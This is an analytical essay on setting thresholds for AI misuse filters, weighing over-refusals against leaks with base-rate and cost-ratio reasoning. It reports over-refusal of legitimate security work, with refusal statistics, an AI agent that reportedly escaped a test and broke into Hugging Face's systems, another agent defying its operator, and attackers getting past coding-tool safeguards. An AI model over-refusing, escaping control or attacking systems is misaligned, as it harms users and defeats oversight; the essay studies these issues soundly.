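*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that detects computer break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small office whose machines produce a million log records a day. Two attempted break-ins a day, each leaving traces in ten records, give a prevalence of 2 in 100,000. If a detector caught every one of those records and had a false positive rate of only 1 in 100,000, a third of its alarms would still be false.

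Lowering that detector's recall to 70% would reduce the share of its alarms that are correct only from 66% to 58%. Raising its false positive rate to 1 in 1,000 would reduce the share to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate was the limiting factor for such systems. He expected a security officer who received 100 false alarms a day to start ignoring all alarms, and cited research on power stations and factories suggesting that operators lose faith in a device well before that.

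An AI filter blocks requests automatically, but the employees who review flagged conversations still have to decide whether to believe each alarm, as the security officer does. Harmless users who learn that most blocks are mistakes also have good reason to rephrase and try again.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. Some waiting makes sense when attackers are rare. If 1 in 10,000 users is an attacker and each block is independent evidence, a user whose first two requests both trigger the 1% filter has a 36% chance of being an attacker. If the third request also triggers it, the chance rises to 98%. But the blocks aren't independent for a vaccine researcher, who may trigger the filter repeatedly with variations on the same question.

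Axelsson's own example was a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, for a disease that 1 person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Doctors therefore follow a positive screening result with further tests before treating anyone. A second test of the same accuracy, with errors unrelated to those of the first, would raise the chance to about 50%. Some AI systems use a second classifier in a similar way, but it helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

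These calculations all assume that recall and the false positive rate stay the same when prevalence changes. In medicine they often change, because they depend on the mix of patients. Metz noted this about the mix of early and advanced disease. People with a similar but harmless condition are also more likely to get a false alarm. Medical researchers call this dependence on the patient mix a spectrum effect.

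A smaller share of a filter's blocks can be right even when harmful requests are more common, because its false positive rate can also be higher. The system in the 10,000-request example caught 45 of 50 attackers and blocked 155 harmless requests, so 22.5% of its blocks were right. Suppose the developer puts the same filter on a research tool for biologists, where 2% of requests seek the target, four times the earlier share. If the false positive rate were still 1.6%, more than half of the blocks would be right. But every question in this product is about biology, and the filter blocks 62% of harmless biology questions. Of 10,000 requests, it would correctly block 180 and wrongly block 6,076, so only 2.9% of its blocks would be right.

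### Test scores that don't carry over

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report indicators of the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) showed that accuracy in the literal sense is of little use. They built a simple keyword filter for 1.7 million online comments, 5.9% of them toxic. The filter caught only 33% of the toxic comments, yet its accuracy was nearly 95%. Removing nothing would have been 94% accurate. In the million-request example, a system that blocked nothing would be 99.99% accurate, which is higher than the d′ = 3 detector's accuracy at any setting in the table.

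Researchers often use the F1 score instead, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 depends on how common harmful requests are, because precision does, and test sets usually contain a far larger share of harmful requests than real traffic. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, for example, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested PreSafe, a method that trains a model to decide whether to refuse before it starts writing out its reasoning. They measured the balance between safety and over-refusal on 500 harmless queries from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, so 38% of the requests were harmful.

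The table compares PreSafe with two other training methods on a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The last two columns show the scores recalculated for traffic in which 1 request in 10,000 is harmful.

| Method | Harmless refused | Harmful refused | F1 in the test | Precision at 1 in 10,000 | F1 at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreSafe | 8.8% | 95.2% | 91.0% | 0.11% | 0.22% |
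| R2D | 37.2% | 94.2% | 74.3% | 0.03% | 0.05% |
| SafeChain | 1.0% | 47.1% | 63.4% | 0.47% | 0.93% |

PreSafe's precision in the test was 87%. If 1 in 10,000 requests were harmful, only about one in 900 of its refusals would be correct. Harmful requests could well be more common than that, but even if they were 1 in 100, its precision would be about 10%.

The ranking also changes. SafeChain has the lowest F1 in the test but the highest when 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, and it overtakes PreSafe once harmful requests make up less than about 6% of traffic. SafeChain still answers more than half of the harmful requests, so a higher F1 doesn't make it the better choice. Of the 100 harmful requests in a million, PreSafe would catch 48 more than SafeChain, but it would also refuse 78,000 more harmless requests. A developer worried about pathogens might accept that. F1 can't determine which is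 better because it doesn't weight the two errors by the harm they do. As Wei and colleagues point out, a summary score also doesn't show whether a platform is blocking too much or too little.

The two refusal rates are the useful part of the results because they don't depend on how many harmful and harmless requests the researchers included. Spectrum effects could still change both rates in deployment, since real attackers disguise their requests and real users ask about subjects that Alpaca barely covers.

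### Prevalence changes, and attackers can change it

Prevalence varies a lot between targets, even on one platform. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) discusses a system for finding abusive accounts, which made up roughly 5% of all accounts. It estimates that accounts linked to child sexual abuse offenders are probably orders of magnitude rarer, so a classifier for them needs much lower error rates to reach the same precision. Prevalence will also differ between AI products. Requests for exploit code are presumably more common in a coding tool than in a homework helper, and more common among security professionals than among other users, though most of those professionals have a good reason to ask. A single precision figure for all of a company's products averages over these differences.

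Prevalence also changes over time. It may jump for a few days after someone publishes a jailbreak or a serious software flaw, and attackers can raise it whenever they like. If one attacker uses a script to send 10,000 extra target requests to the d′ = 3 detector, prevalence rises from 0.01% to about 1%. At the 1% setting, the share of blocks that are correct then rises from 0.7% to 43%, but the filter has not improved. It still blocks the same 10,000 harmless requests, and about 2,500 of the new target requests get through. Conversely, if a filter drives attackers away, a smaller share of its blocks will be correct because fewer of the requests it receives are target requests.

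Counting users instead of requests would limit the effect of a single busy attacker, as long as the attacker doesn't open thousands of accounts.

### Estimating what nobody reviewed

A developer has to estimate prevalence from labelled requests, and the easiest ones to label are those the filter has already flagged. In the million-request example, reviewers who looked only at flagged requests would find the 75 correct blocks and the 10,000 wrong ones but miss the 25 leaks. Recall would look like 100%, because the filter had caught every target request they knew of. Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when only patients who test positive get the biopsy that would show whether the result was right.

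Treating flagged requests as typical of all traffic would be an even worse mistake. In *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (2022), 13–20% of machine-flagged videos broke the platform's rules, but the proportion in live traffic was very low.

The remedy is to label a random sample of the answered requests too, but leaks are so rare that the sample has to be huge. There are 25 leaks in 990,000 answered requests, or about 1 in 40,000, so a sample of 10,000 would probably contain none. Wei and colleagues aimed to estimate the rate of missed content to within 20%, with 95% confidence. Matching that precision here would take a sample containing about 96 leaks, which means labelling 3.8 million requests.

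They recommend stratified sampling, which needs fewer labels. A classifier sorts the unflagged items into groups by score, people label a random sample from each group, and the researchers weight each group's result by its size. In their tests on online comments, this cut labelling by up to half. Leaks tend to cluster just below the threshold. For the d′ = 3 detector, 16 of the 25 leaks are among the 40,000 answered requests with the highest scores. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because people still label a sample from every group. Labelling only the high-scoring group would miss the well-disguised attacks.

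*Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) illustrates how a low violation rate among unflagged items can hide many missed violations. The researchers chose a low threshold for flagging Reddit comments, and human reviewers found that about one flagged comment in five broke the rules. They also labelled 400 unflagged comments, found violations in 1.25% of them, and described this as a low false negative rate. But unflagged comments usually far outnumber flagged ones. If the classifiers had flagged 5% of all comments, flagged violations would make up about 1% of all comments and unflagged violations about 1.2%, so the system would have missed more than half of the violations. The sample of unflagged comments contained only five violations, so the true rate could also be well above or below 1.25%.

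Axelsson's argument also applies to the people or AI models that label requests. Suppose they wrongly mark 1 harmless request in 1,000 as a target. If 1 in 40,000 answered requests is truly a target, they would report about 40 false leaks for every real one. Any sample of unflagged traffic therefore needs a second, careful check of every request the labellers mark as a target.

### Reviewers miss rare targets

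People also get worse at spotting a target when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, volunteers' miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. With these included, about 1% of cases had cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, at 50% prevalence, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

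False alarms were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers think the radiologists mainly used a stricter threshold for flagging cases in the clinic. The rates give a d′ of 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so the radiologists may also have been somewhat worse at telling the cases apart in the clinic, although 50 cases of each kind are too few to be sure. The setting changed along with the prevalence. The researchers considered this unavoidable because radiologists would notice if half of their real patients had cancer.

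Later studies disagree about the cause. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributed many of the misses to hasty responses, which people can correct if given the chance. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared 10% and 50% prevalence in 60 people and attributed most misses to drifting attention. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses at low prevalence, even among novices, perhaps because its task was fairly easy.

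Attempts to help people miss fewer rare targets have been disappointing. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including working in pairs and forcing slower responses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that readers did not find more cancers when known test cases were inserted than when two people read each scan. Inserted cases can still be used to measure how many targets reviewers miss, as Evans and colleagues did.

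### The category widens

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found what looks like the opposite effect. In their first study, 21 students judged whether each of 1,000 dots, ranging in color from purple to blue, was blue. For some of them, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Warning people about the drop didn't prevent this shift, nor did asking them to be consistent and offering $10 to the five most consistent.

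In the last of the seven studies, whose task is the closest to reviewing AI requests, 84 students decided whether to approve proposals for scientific experiments. When the share of unethical proposals fell from 33% to 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous proposals.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) reconciled the two findings in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. They repeated the dot task online, cutting the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%, and analysed answers from 51 people. People became stricter about calling a dot blue when they got feedback after every answer, and more lenient when they got none. Their skill at telling the colours apart (d′) hardly changed in either case, so rarity had shifted their threshold. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that people who did the version with feedback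 first did not become more lenient in the version without it. Levari worked on both papers. *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page on the open-research site FORRT, lists the original study as a candidate for replication and includes a call for collaborators.

If these results apply to people who review AI traffic, the bias in a company's figures depends on the feedback its reviewers get. Those who get regular feedback would tend to miss real targets, which would make leakage look lower than it is. Those who get none would gradually start counting borderline requests as targets, which would make the filter's precision look better than it is and could hide a real fall in harmful requests.

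The same labels often become training data for the next classifier. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied the labelling of rare cases using pictures of blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and a majority vote missed slightly more. Adding votes helps only when each labeller is right more than half the time. If three labellers each have a 48.9% chance of recognising a cancerous cell, the chance that at least two of them do is 48.4%.

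In a field experiment, 290 people on a medical labelling app judged whether cells were cancerous. In every condition, 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. The researchers mixed in other images on which labellers got feedback, and varied the share of these that showed cancerous cells and whether labellers answered yes or no or gave a probability. When half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells instead of 20%, labellers missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. When the share was 20% in both sets of images and labellers answered yes or no, their combined labels missed 28% of the cancerous cells, and image classifiers trained on those labels missed 24%.

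The lowest miss rate came from asking for probabilities instead. The researchers corrected each person's probabilities, averaged them, and corrected the average again, using images with known answers to fit a formula:

corrected log-odds = α × log-odds of the average + β

Here α stretches or shrinks the labellers' confidence, and β shifts all their answers towards "cancerous" or away from it. With 20% prevalence in the feedback, the formula cut the miss rate to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. When AI misuse is rare, false alarms would far outnumber real cases even at that 3% rate. Fitting the formula also takes many known targets, and a developer whose reviewers see only flagged traffic would have no known examples of the targets that the filter misses.

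## How many over-refusals is one leak worth?

At its 1% setting, the d′ = 3 detector blocks 10,000 harmless requests to stop 75 target requests. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many over-refusals someone considers as bad as one leak. Given this ratio and the prevalence of target requests, a short calculation gives the best threshold. A developer who never picks a ratio still acts on one, because any sensible threshold is the best one for some ratio.

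### From a cost ratio to a threshold

Suppose a request has a probability q of seeking the target concept. If the system blocks it, the expected cost is (1 − q) times the cost of an over-refusal. If the system answers it, the expected cost is q times the cost of a leak. Blocking is cheaper when:

q/(1 − q) > cost of an over-refusal / cost of a leak

By Bayes' theorem, the odds on the left are p/(1 − p) times the likelihood ratio, where p is the prevalence. Rearranging gives the rule:

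block when likelihood ratio > ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of an over-refusal / cost of a leak)

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, credit this result to the 1954 paper by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox. The full version also counts the benefits of correct decisions, but someone who can't estimate each cost and benefit can estimate just the ratio. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives an equivalent rule for machine learning and shows that the costs affect the decision only through a single number.

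When both sets of scores are normal with equal spread, the best threshold lies ln(likelihood ratio)/d′ above the midpoint between the two means. This follows from a formula in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024). If 1 request in 10,000 seeks the target and a leak is as bad as 1,000 over-refusals, the system should block when the likelihood ratio exceeds 9,999/1,000, or about 10. Here the midpoint is 1.5 and d′ is 3, so the threshold is 1.5 + ln(10)/3, or about 2.27.

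| Cost ratio | Likelihood ratio at the threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Recall | Over-refusals per million requests | Leaks per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,999 | 0.0002% | 6% | 2 | 94 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.2% | 77% | 11,700 | 23 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 6.7% | 93% | 66,800 | 7 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 23% | 99% | 232,000 | 1 |

Anyone who tunes a filter for accuracy is using the first row, because accuracy counts every error equally. In the last row, the system blocks nearly a quarter of all harmless requests. Compared with the row above, it prevents between five and six more leaks per million requests, with about 30,000 additional over-refusals for each leak prevented.

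If requests for the target become ten times rarer, the threshold changes as much as if one leak were worth a tenth as many over-refusals. If only 1 request in 100,000 sought the target, a developer who considers one leak as bad as 10,000 over-refusals should block 1.2% of harmless requests instead of 6.7%. A very harmful but very rare target can therefore justify less blocking than a milder, more common one.

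One product may also need several ratios. In Elkan's example of card fraud, wrongly refusing a payment costs the bank $20 in annoyance plus its 2% fee, while refusing a fraudulent one saves the full amount and brings in another $20. The bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above 15.5%, and a $10,000 payment if it is above 2.1%. By the same reasoning, a request about growing a pathogen should have a lower refusal threshold than an equally suspicious request about guessing a password.

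### Thresholds that hide a ratio

Youden's index, the measure that RefusalBench used to rank models, is recall minus the false positive rate. It peaks where the slope of the ROC curve, and so the likelihood ratio at the threshold, is 1. By the rule above, that threshold is best only if the cost ratio equals (1 − p)/p. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, maximising the index therefore means treating one leak as being as bad as 9,999 over-refusals.

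Youden's J gives a percentage point of recall the same weight as a percentage point of false positive rate. In a million requests of which 100 are targets, the first is one target request and the second is about 10,000 harmless ones, so the index treats one leak as equal to about 10,000 over-refusals. If prevalence rose to 1 in 100, the index would pick the same threshold, but one leak would equal only 99 over-refusals. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, doubts that anyone's preferences vary with prevalence this way. An oncologist is unlikely to judge a missed lung cancer differently in men and women just because the disease is more common in men.

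Smits does defend the index for mass screening, where a positive result only sends someone to a doctor. The same defence applies to a first-stage classifier that only passes conversations to a second one. The medical tutorial *From blue November to broader diagnosis* still teaches the index, but calls the choice of which error matters more "a clinical decision, not a statistical one".

A default threshold can set this ratio without anyone noticing. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and its probabilities are accurate for that mixture. A score of 0.5 then means a likelihood ratio of 1. If only 1 in 10,000 actual requests is harmful, Elkan's formula for adjusting scores to a different prevalence converts that 0.5 to a 0.01% chance of harm. Blocking everything above 0.5, the usual default, therefore implies that one leak is as bad as 9,999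 over-refusals. A threshold of 0.99 would imply about 100.

Doctors read ratios off thresholds in much the same way. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor who orders a biopsy when the risk of aggressive prostate cancer is above 10%. A 10% risk is odds of 1 to 9, so the doctor is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*, a study of heart patients, reports results at thresholds from 5% to 30%, which correspond to ratios from 19 down to 2.3. Ratios in the thousands are far outside that range, so medical practice offers little guidance here.

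For the d′ = 3 detector at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, dividing 9,999 by the slope of the ROC curve at a given setting tells us how many over-refusals one leak must be worth for that setting to be optimal. The answer is about 85 when the detector blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, 840 at 1% and 6,500 at 5%. These figures describe the requests right at the threshold, not the average blocked request. At the 1% setting, the detector blocks an average of 133 harmless requests for each target it catches, but about 840 per target among the least suspicious requests it blocks. Someone who thought a leak was worth 500 over-refusals would prefer this filter to none but would still want a higher threshold.

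An outsider who knows only the false positive rate can't do this calculation. If 1 request in a million sought the target, the 0.1% setting would imply a ratio of about 8,500 instead of 85.

### Comparing filters when people disagree about the ratio

Vickers and Elkin introduced a way to compare medical tests across a range of ratios in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). For each ratio, it gives a filter's net benefit:

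net benefit = p × recall − (1 − p) × false positive rate / cost ratio

Vickers and colleagues liken this to calculating the profit of an importer who buys wine in euros and sells it in dollars. Targets caught are the income, over-refusals are the expenses, and the cost ratio is the exchange rate. Per million requests, the 1% setting catches 75 targets and produces 10,000 over-refusals. At a ratio of 1,000, those over-refusals cancel out 10 targets (10,000/1,000), so the net benefit is 65, the same as catching 65 targets without blocking any harmless requests.

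| Setting | Cost ratio 100 | Cost ratio 1,000 | Cost ratio 10,000 | Cost ratio 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Block 0.1% of harmless requests | 36 | 45 | 46 | 46 |
| Block 1% | −25 | 65 | 74 | 75 |
| Block 5% | −409 | 41 | 86 | 91 |
| Block everything | −9,899 | −900 | 0 | 90 |

A decision curve plots each row of the table as a line. People who disagree about the exact ratio can still agree on a setting if its line is the highest across the range of ratios they all find plausible. The table also shows that at a ratio of 100, the 1% setting is worse than having no filter.

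The last column helps check very high ratios. Someone who believes a leak is as bad as 100,000 over-refusals should see little difference between the 5% setting and refusing every request. Few people would accept that for a general chatbot, which suggests that most people either hold a lower ratio or think target requests are much rarer than 1 in 10,000.

### Limits instead of prices

A developer who doesn't want to choose a ratio can cap one error rate and minimise the other, as in the Neyman-Pearson lemma. Swets and colleagues suggest this when someone can say that a certain false positive rate is acceptable and anything higher is intolerable.

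Choosing which error to cap is a value choice because it determines who gains when the detector improves. Suppose better training raises d′ from 3 to 4. If the developer has capped over-refusal at 1%, leakage falls from 25% to 5% and harmless users gain nothing. If the developer has capped leakage at 25%, the same improvement cuts over-refusal from 1% to 0.04% and stops no additional attackers. If the developer instead sets no cap and counts one leak as 1,000 over-refusals, both errors fall, over-refusal to 0.5% and leakage to 8%.

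A cap on the leakage rate also implies a ratio between the harm of a leak and the harm of an over-refusal. To keep leakage to 1%, the d′ = 3 detector has to block 25% of harmless requests, which at our usual prevalence makes sense only if a leak is as bad as about 119,000 over-refusals. The cap also doesn't limit the number of leaks. If attackers send ten times as many requests, ten times as many get through, and the developer is still within the cap.

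Some people would object to weighing a catastrophe against any number of over-refusals. One reason is that a million people who each lose five minutes don't together suffer anything comparable to a death, so adding up their annoyance is a mistake. Another is that a developer can relax an overcautious filter next month but can't undo a pandemic. A more practical worry is that nobody can check a company's estimate of the harm from a leak, and a company that wants to release a product has a motive to estimate low. Outsiders could more easily audit a published cap, provided the test is large enough to allow for sampling error.

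Taken literally, the objection to weighing leaks against over-refusals would require the system to block everything. If no number of over-refusals could be as bad as one leak, the best threshold would be a likelihood ratio of zero. Aviation security has the same problem. The *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022), on deciding which passengers need extra screening, points out that the scores of dangerous and harmless people overlap however accurate the algorithm is. An authority that lets anyone board without a full search accepts some risk of an attack in exchange for shorter queues.

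A leak usually raises the chance of a catastrophe only slightly, so it should count for much less than the catastrophe itself. Suppose a catastrophe is as bad as 10 billion over-refusals and a leak makes it more likely by one in a million. The leak is then worth 10,000 over-refusals. The one-in-a-million figure would be a guess, but a developer can account for the uncertainty by averaging over the possible values. If a leak has a 99% chance of being worth 100 over-refusals and a 1% chance of being worth a million, the right figure is about 10,100. A developer who used the most likely value, 100, would undervalue the leak by a factor of about a hundred.

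Some over-refusals do far more harm than wasting five minutes. If a block delays a vaccine or the response to an attack on a hospital, people may die from the over-refusal as well as from a leak, so the argument about trivial losses no longer applies.

The worry about self-serving estimates is harder to answer. It is a reason to have someone outside the company set a cap for the most dangerous subjects, though whoever sets it should still work out the ratio of over-refusals to leaks that it implies.

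### What a leak adds

Elkan warns against measuring costs from different baselines. The cost of a leak is the difference between what the attacker does with the answer and what the same attacker would have done if blocked. The CJS scale's capability-gain score is based on the same comparison. The cost is therefore the sum, over possible attacks, of the probability that the requester would act on the answer, times the increase in the chance of success, times the harm.

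Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that the increase is small for hacking. Open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, and attackers can remove their safety training. Saxe also thinks attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, which their developers monitor. On this view, filters mostly hold back defenders, who outnumber attackers and can check their own software before releasing it.

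Saxe offers this as a position and doesn't measure how much a leak helps anyone. A few months' lead can also matter a great deal if attackers use it to find flaws before defenders patch them. In *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, simeon_c (2026) also wants fewer hacking safeguards, but writes that sophisticated attackers got round the safeguards of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in some of the most serious recent attacks. If so, they presumably found Claude Code better than the unrestricted alternatives.

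The same baseline applies to harmless users. If a good open-weight model makes a leak less harmful because the attacker could have used that model anyway, it also makes an over-refusal less harmful because the defender can use it too. If it halves both harms, their ratio and the best threshold don't change. Saxe's argument therefore depends on attackers being able to switch models more easily than defenders can. That is plausible, since a company may lack the hardware or forbid unapproved software, but the size of the difference needs to be measured.

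### What an over-refusal costs

Most harmless users lose only the time it takes to rephrase the question or find the answer elsewhere. If that is five minutes, a cost ratio of 10,000 makes one leak equivalent to about 830 hours of lost time. But rare, severe cases matter as much for over-refusals as they do for leaks. If 1 over-refusal in 100 wastes 50 hours of work, the average loss rises from 5 minutes to 35, and the ratio falls to about 1,400. The best setting for the d′ = 3 detector then blocks 1.6% of harmless requests instead of 6.7%.

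Filters are also likely to start by blocking the harmless requests where a refusal does the most harm, because the harmless requests with the highest scores are those that most resemble an attack. For *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 requests from a US student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing weak points before an attack) and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. An estimate based on the harm of refusing an average harmless request would miss this pattern.

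Explaining a request's purpose didn't reduce refusals. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, such as being on the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. The two groups may have asked for different things, but when the researchers removed the mentions of authorisation from the first group, its refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Perhaps the models learned to treat these claims as suspicious because attackers often make them.

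The best-known case of safeguards blocking defensive work comes from July 2026, when an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that Hugging Face was investigating the incident with OpenAI.

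In *The safety penalty*, a post for Cisco's security group Talos, Bianco (2026) uses this case to argue that companies should not depend on models that may refuse. He writes that the attacker was an unreleased OpenAI model that had broken out of a test with its safeguards removed. He calls the burden of blocked security work a "safety penalty" that attackers don't face. He also says that switching models delayed Hugging Face's response, and that most companies couldn't have switched so quickly.

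Talos sells incident response, so it has a commercial interest in persuading companies that they are unprepared. Hugging Face's own account is milder. The company doesn't say how long the switch took, but reports that AI analysis did in hours what would usually take days. Because Hugging Face ran the model itself, the attacker's data and stolen credentials also stayed in-house. The company wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. The incident shows that filters can block urgent defensive work, but not how much damage this does. A company without spare hardware might have fared much worse.

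Some users don't come back after a refusal. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that security companies are redesigning their products to switch between models, including open-weight ones they host themselves. A practitioner told SC Media that he still used the older Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models blocked more legitimate analysis. When users leave for unfiltered models, the developer can no longer see their requests, including the few that turn out to be harmful. Falling back to a weaker model can reduce the harm from each over-refusal, but only if that model is good enough to keep these users.

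Suppression might also harm the model's behaviour in general, though this is more speculative. After an incident in which an AI agent defied his cofounder, simeon_c argued that training a model to resist every attempt at misuse makes it behave badly near the forbidden subjects. He would remove most hacking safeguards and the biology safeguards trained into the model, but keep separate biology classifiers. He bases his view largely on that single incident. He proposes testing it by giving models prompts at varying distances from hacking and measuring misbehaviour, but reports no results. Hacking tasks also give an agent more opportunities to do something drastic, so a good test would have to control for that. Even if he is right, the harm would come mainly from how the developer trained the model, and changing a classifier's threshold would do little to reduce it.

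### Who pays and who notices

The victims of a leak are mostly strangers to the developer, such as a company whose files an attacker encrypts. Over-refusals harm the developer's own users and people who depend on their work, including patients waiting for a drug. The developer bears only part of the harm in either case. It loses some subscriptions when it blocks too much, and risks lawsuits, regulation and bad publicity when it blocks too little. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, so it would bear only a tiny fraction of the harm from a leak that contributed to a pandemic. A cost ratio based on the developer's own losses could therefore be too low for the worst targets, even if it is too high for minor ones that attract bad publicity.

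Publicity probably favours blocking, because a leak can be easier to report on than an over-refusal. Once investigators trace an attack to a model, journalists have a victim, a date and a transcript, and can ask why the filter failed. Many leaks are never traced, since attackers have good reason to keep quiet. But the harm from an over-refusal is usually something that didn't happen, such as an experiment a scientist abandoned or a flaw nobody found. The losses are also spread over many people, few of whom will complain about a single refusal.

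Automation may make these losses even harder to see. A person can rephrase a refused question, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an autonomous security agent might fail silently, leaving a system exposed while reporting that the job is done. Bianco advises companies to track how often models refuse their requests. This would help, but it would miss the requests that analysts have stopped sending.

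## How can a threshold be set from limited data?

The calculations so far assume that the developer knows the exact distribution of a detector's scores. In practice, the developer has a sample of logged requests and some target examples, and only a few of the harmless requests score high enough to help set the threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, only about ten of 10,000 harmless requests score above the threshold.

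A workable procedure has seven steps:

1. Fix the policy, so that reviewers know which requests count as target requests.
2. Collect harmless requests from the product's own traffic, and target examples from as many sources as possible. Exclude anything that the classifier saw in training.
3. Choose which error to limit, the highest acceptable rate, and how confident to be of staying below it.
4. Set the threshold on one sample.
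5. Measure both errors on a second sample, without adjusting the threshold again.
6. Run the filter silently on live traffic, logging what it would block, while the existing safeguards stay on.
7. Repeat the process when the traffic, the policy or the model changes.

The second sample matters because a developer who compares many settings on one sample tends to pick a setting that was lucky there.

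The silent run is a useful check that needs almost no labelling. If 1 request in 10,000 seeks the target, target requests can add at most 0.01 percentage points to the share of traffic that the filter flags. A filter that is meant to block 0.1% of harmless requests but flags 0.4% of live traffic is therefore flagging about four times as many harmless requests as intended. The silent run can't show how attackers will respond, because nobody has been blocked yet.

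### Bounds for rare errors

Suppose the true error rate is p and the developer tests n independent requests. The chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. Gray Swan's automated attacker, for example, got useful information from Fable 5.1 on none of 100 harmful queries. Even if those 100 were a random sample of harmful queries, the attacker's true success rate could be as high as 3%.

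When a test does find errors, the bound is the value of p at which so few errors would have only a 5% chance.

| Errors in 3,000 requests | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.07% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.17% | 0.35% |

These bounds hold only if the requests are independent. One person's requests tend to be alike, so 3,000 requests from 30 people are much less informative than one request each from 3,000 people.

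Similar reasoning shows how many harmless requests it takes to set a threshold. Suppose the developer uses the highest score among n harmless requests as the threshold and wants a false positive rate of at most 0.1%. Let c be the unknown score that exactly 0.1% of harmless requests exceed. The filter breaks the limit only if its threshold is below c, which means that all n sampled scores were below c. Each has a 99.9% chance of that, so the chance of breaking the limit is 0.999ⁿ. Keeping this chance to 5% requires:

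n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) = 2,994.2

The developer therefore needs at least 2,995 harmless requests. For a limit of 0.05%, replacing 0.999 with 0.9995 gives 5,990.

Measuring the rate precisely takes far more data than keeping it below a limit. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) gives the approximate rule n = 4/(r²p), where n is the number of harmless requests needed, p is the rate, and r is the acceptable relative error. Measuring a rate of 0.1% to within a quarter of its value takes 64,000 harmless requests, and measuring a rate of 0.01% with the same relative error takes 640,000.

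A sample of real traffic may also contain a few target requests. If 1 in 10,000 requests is for the target, a sample of 2,995 has about a one in four chance of including at least one. That request could easily have the highest score, which would set the threshold too high and reduce recall. Reviewers should read the highest-scoring requests and remove any that are for the target, but they must not remove harmless requests that merely look suspicious, because those are the false positives that the limit is meant to cover.

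### Two ways to guarantee a limit

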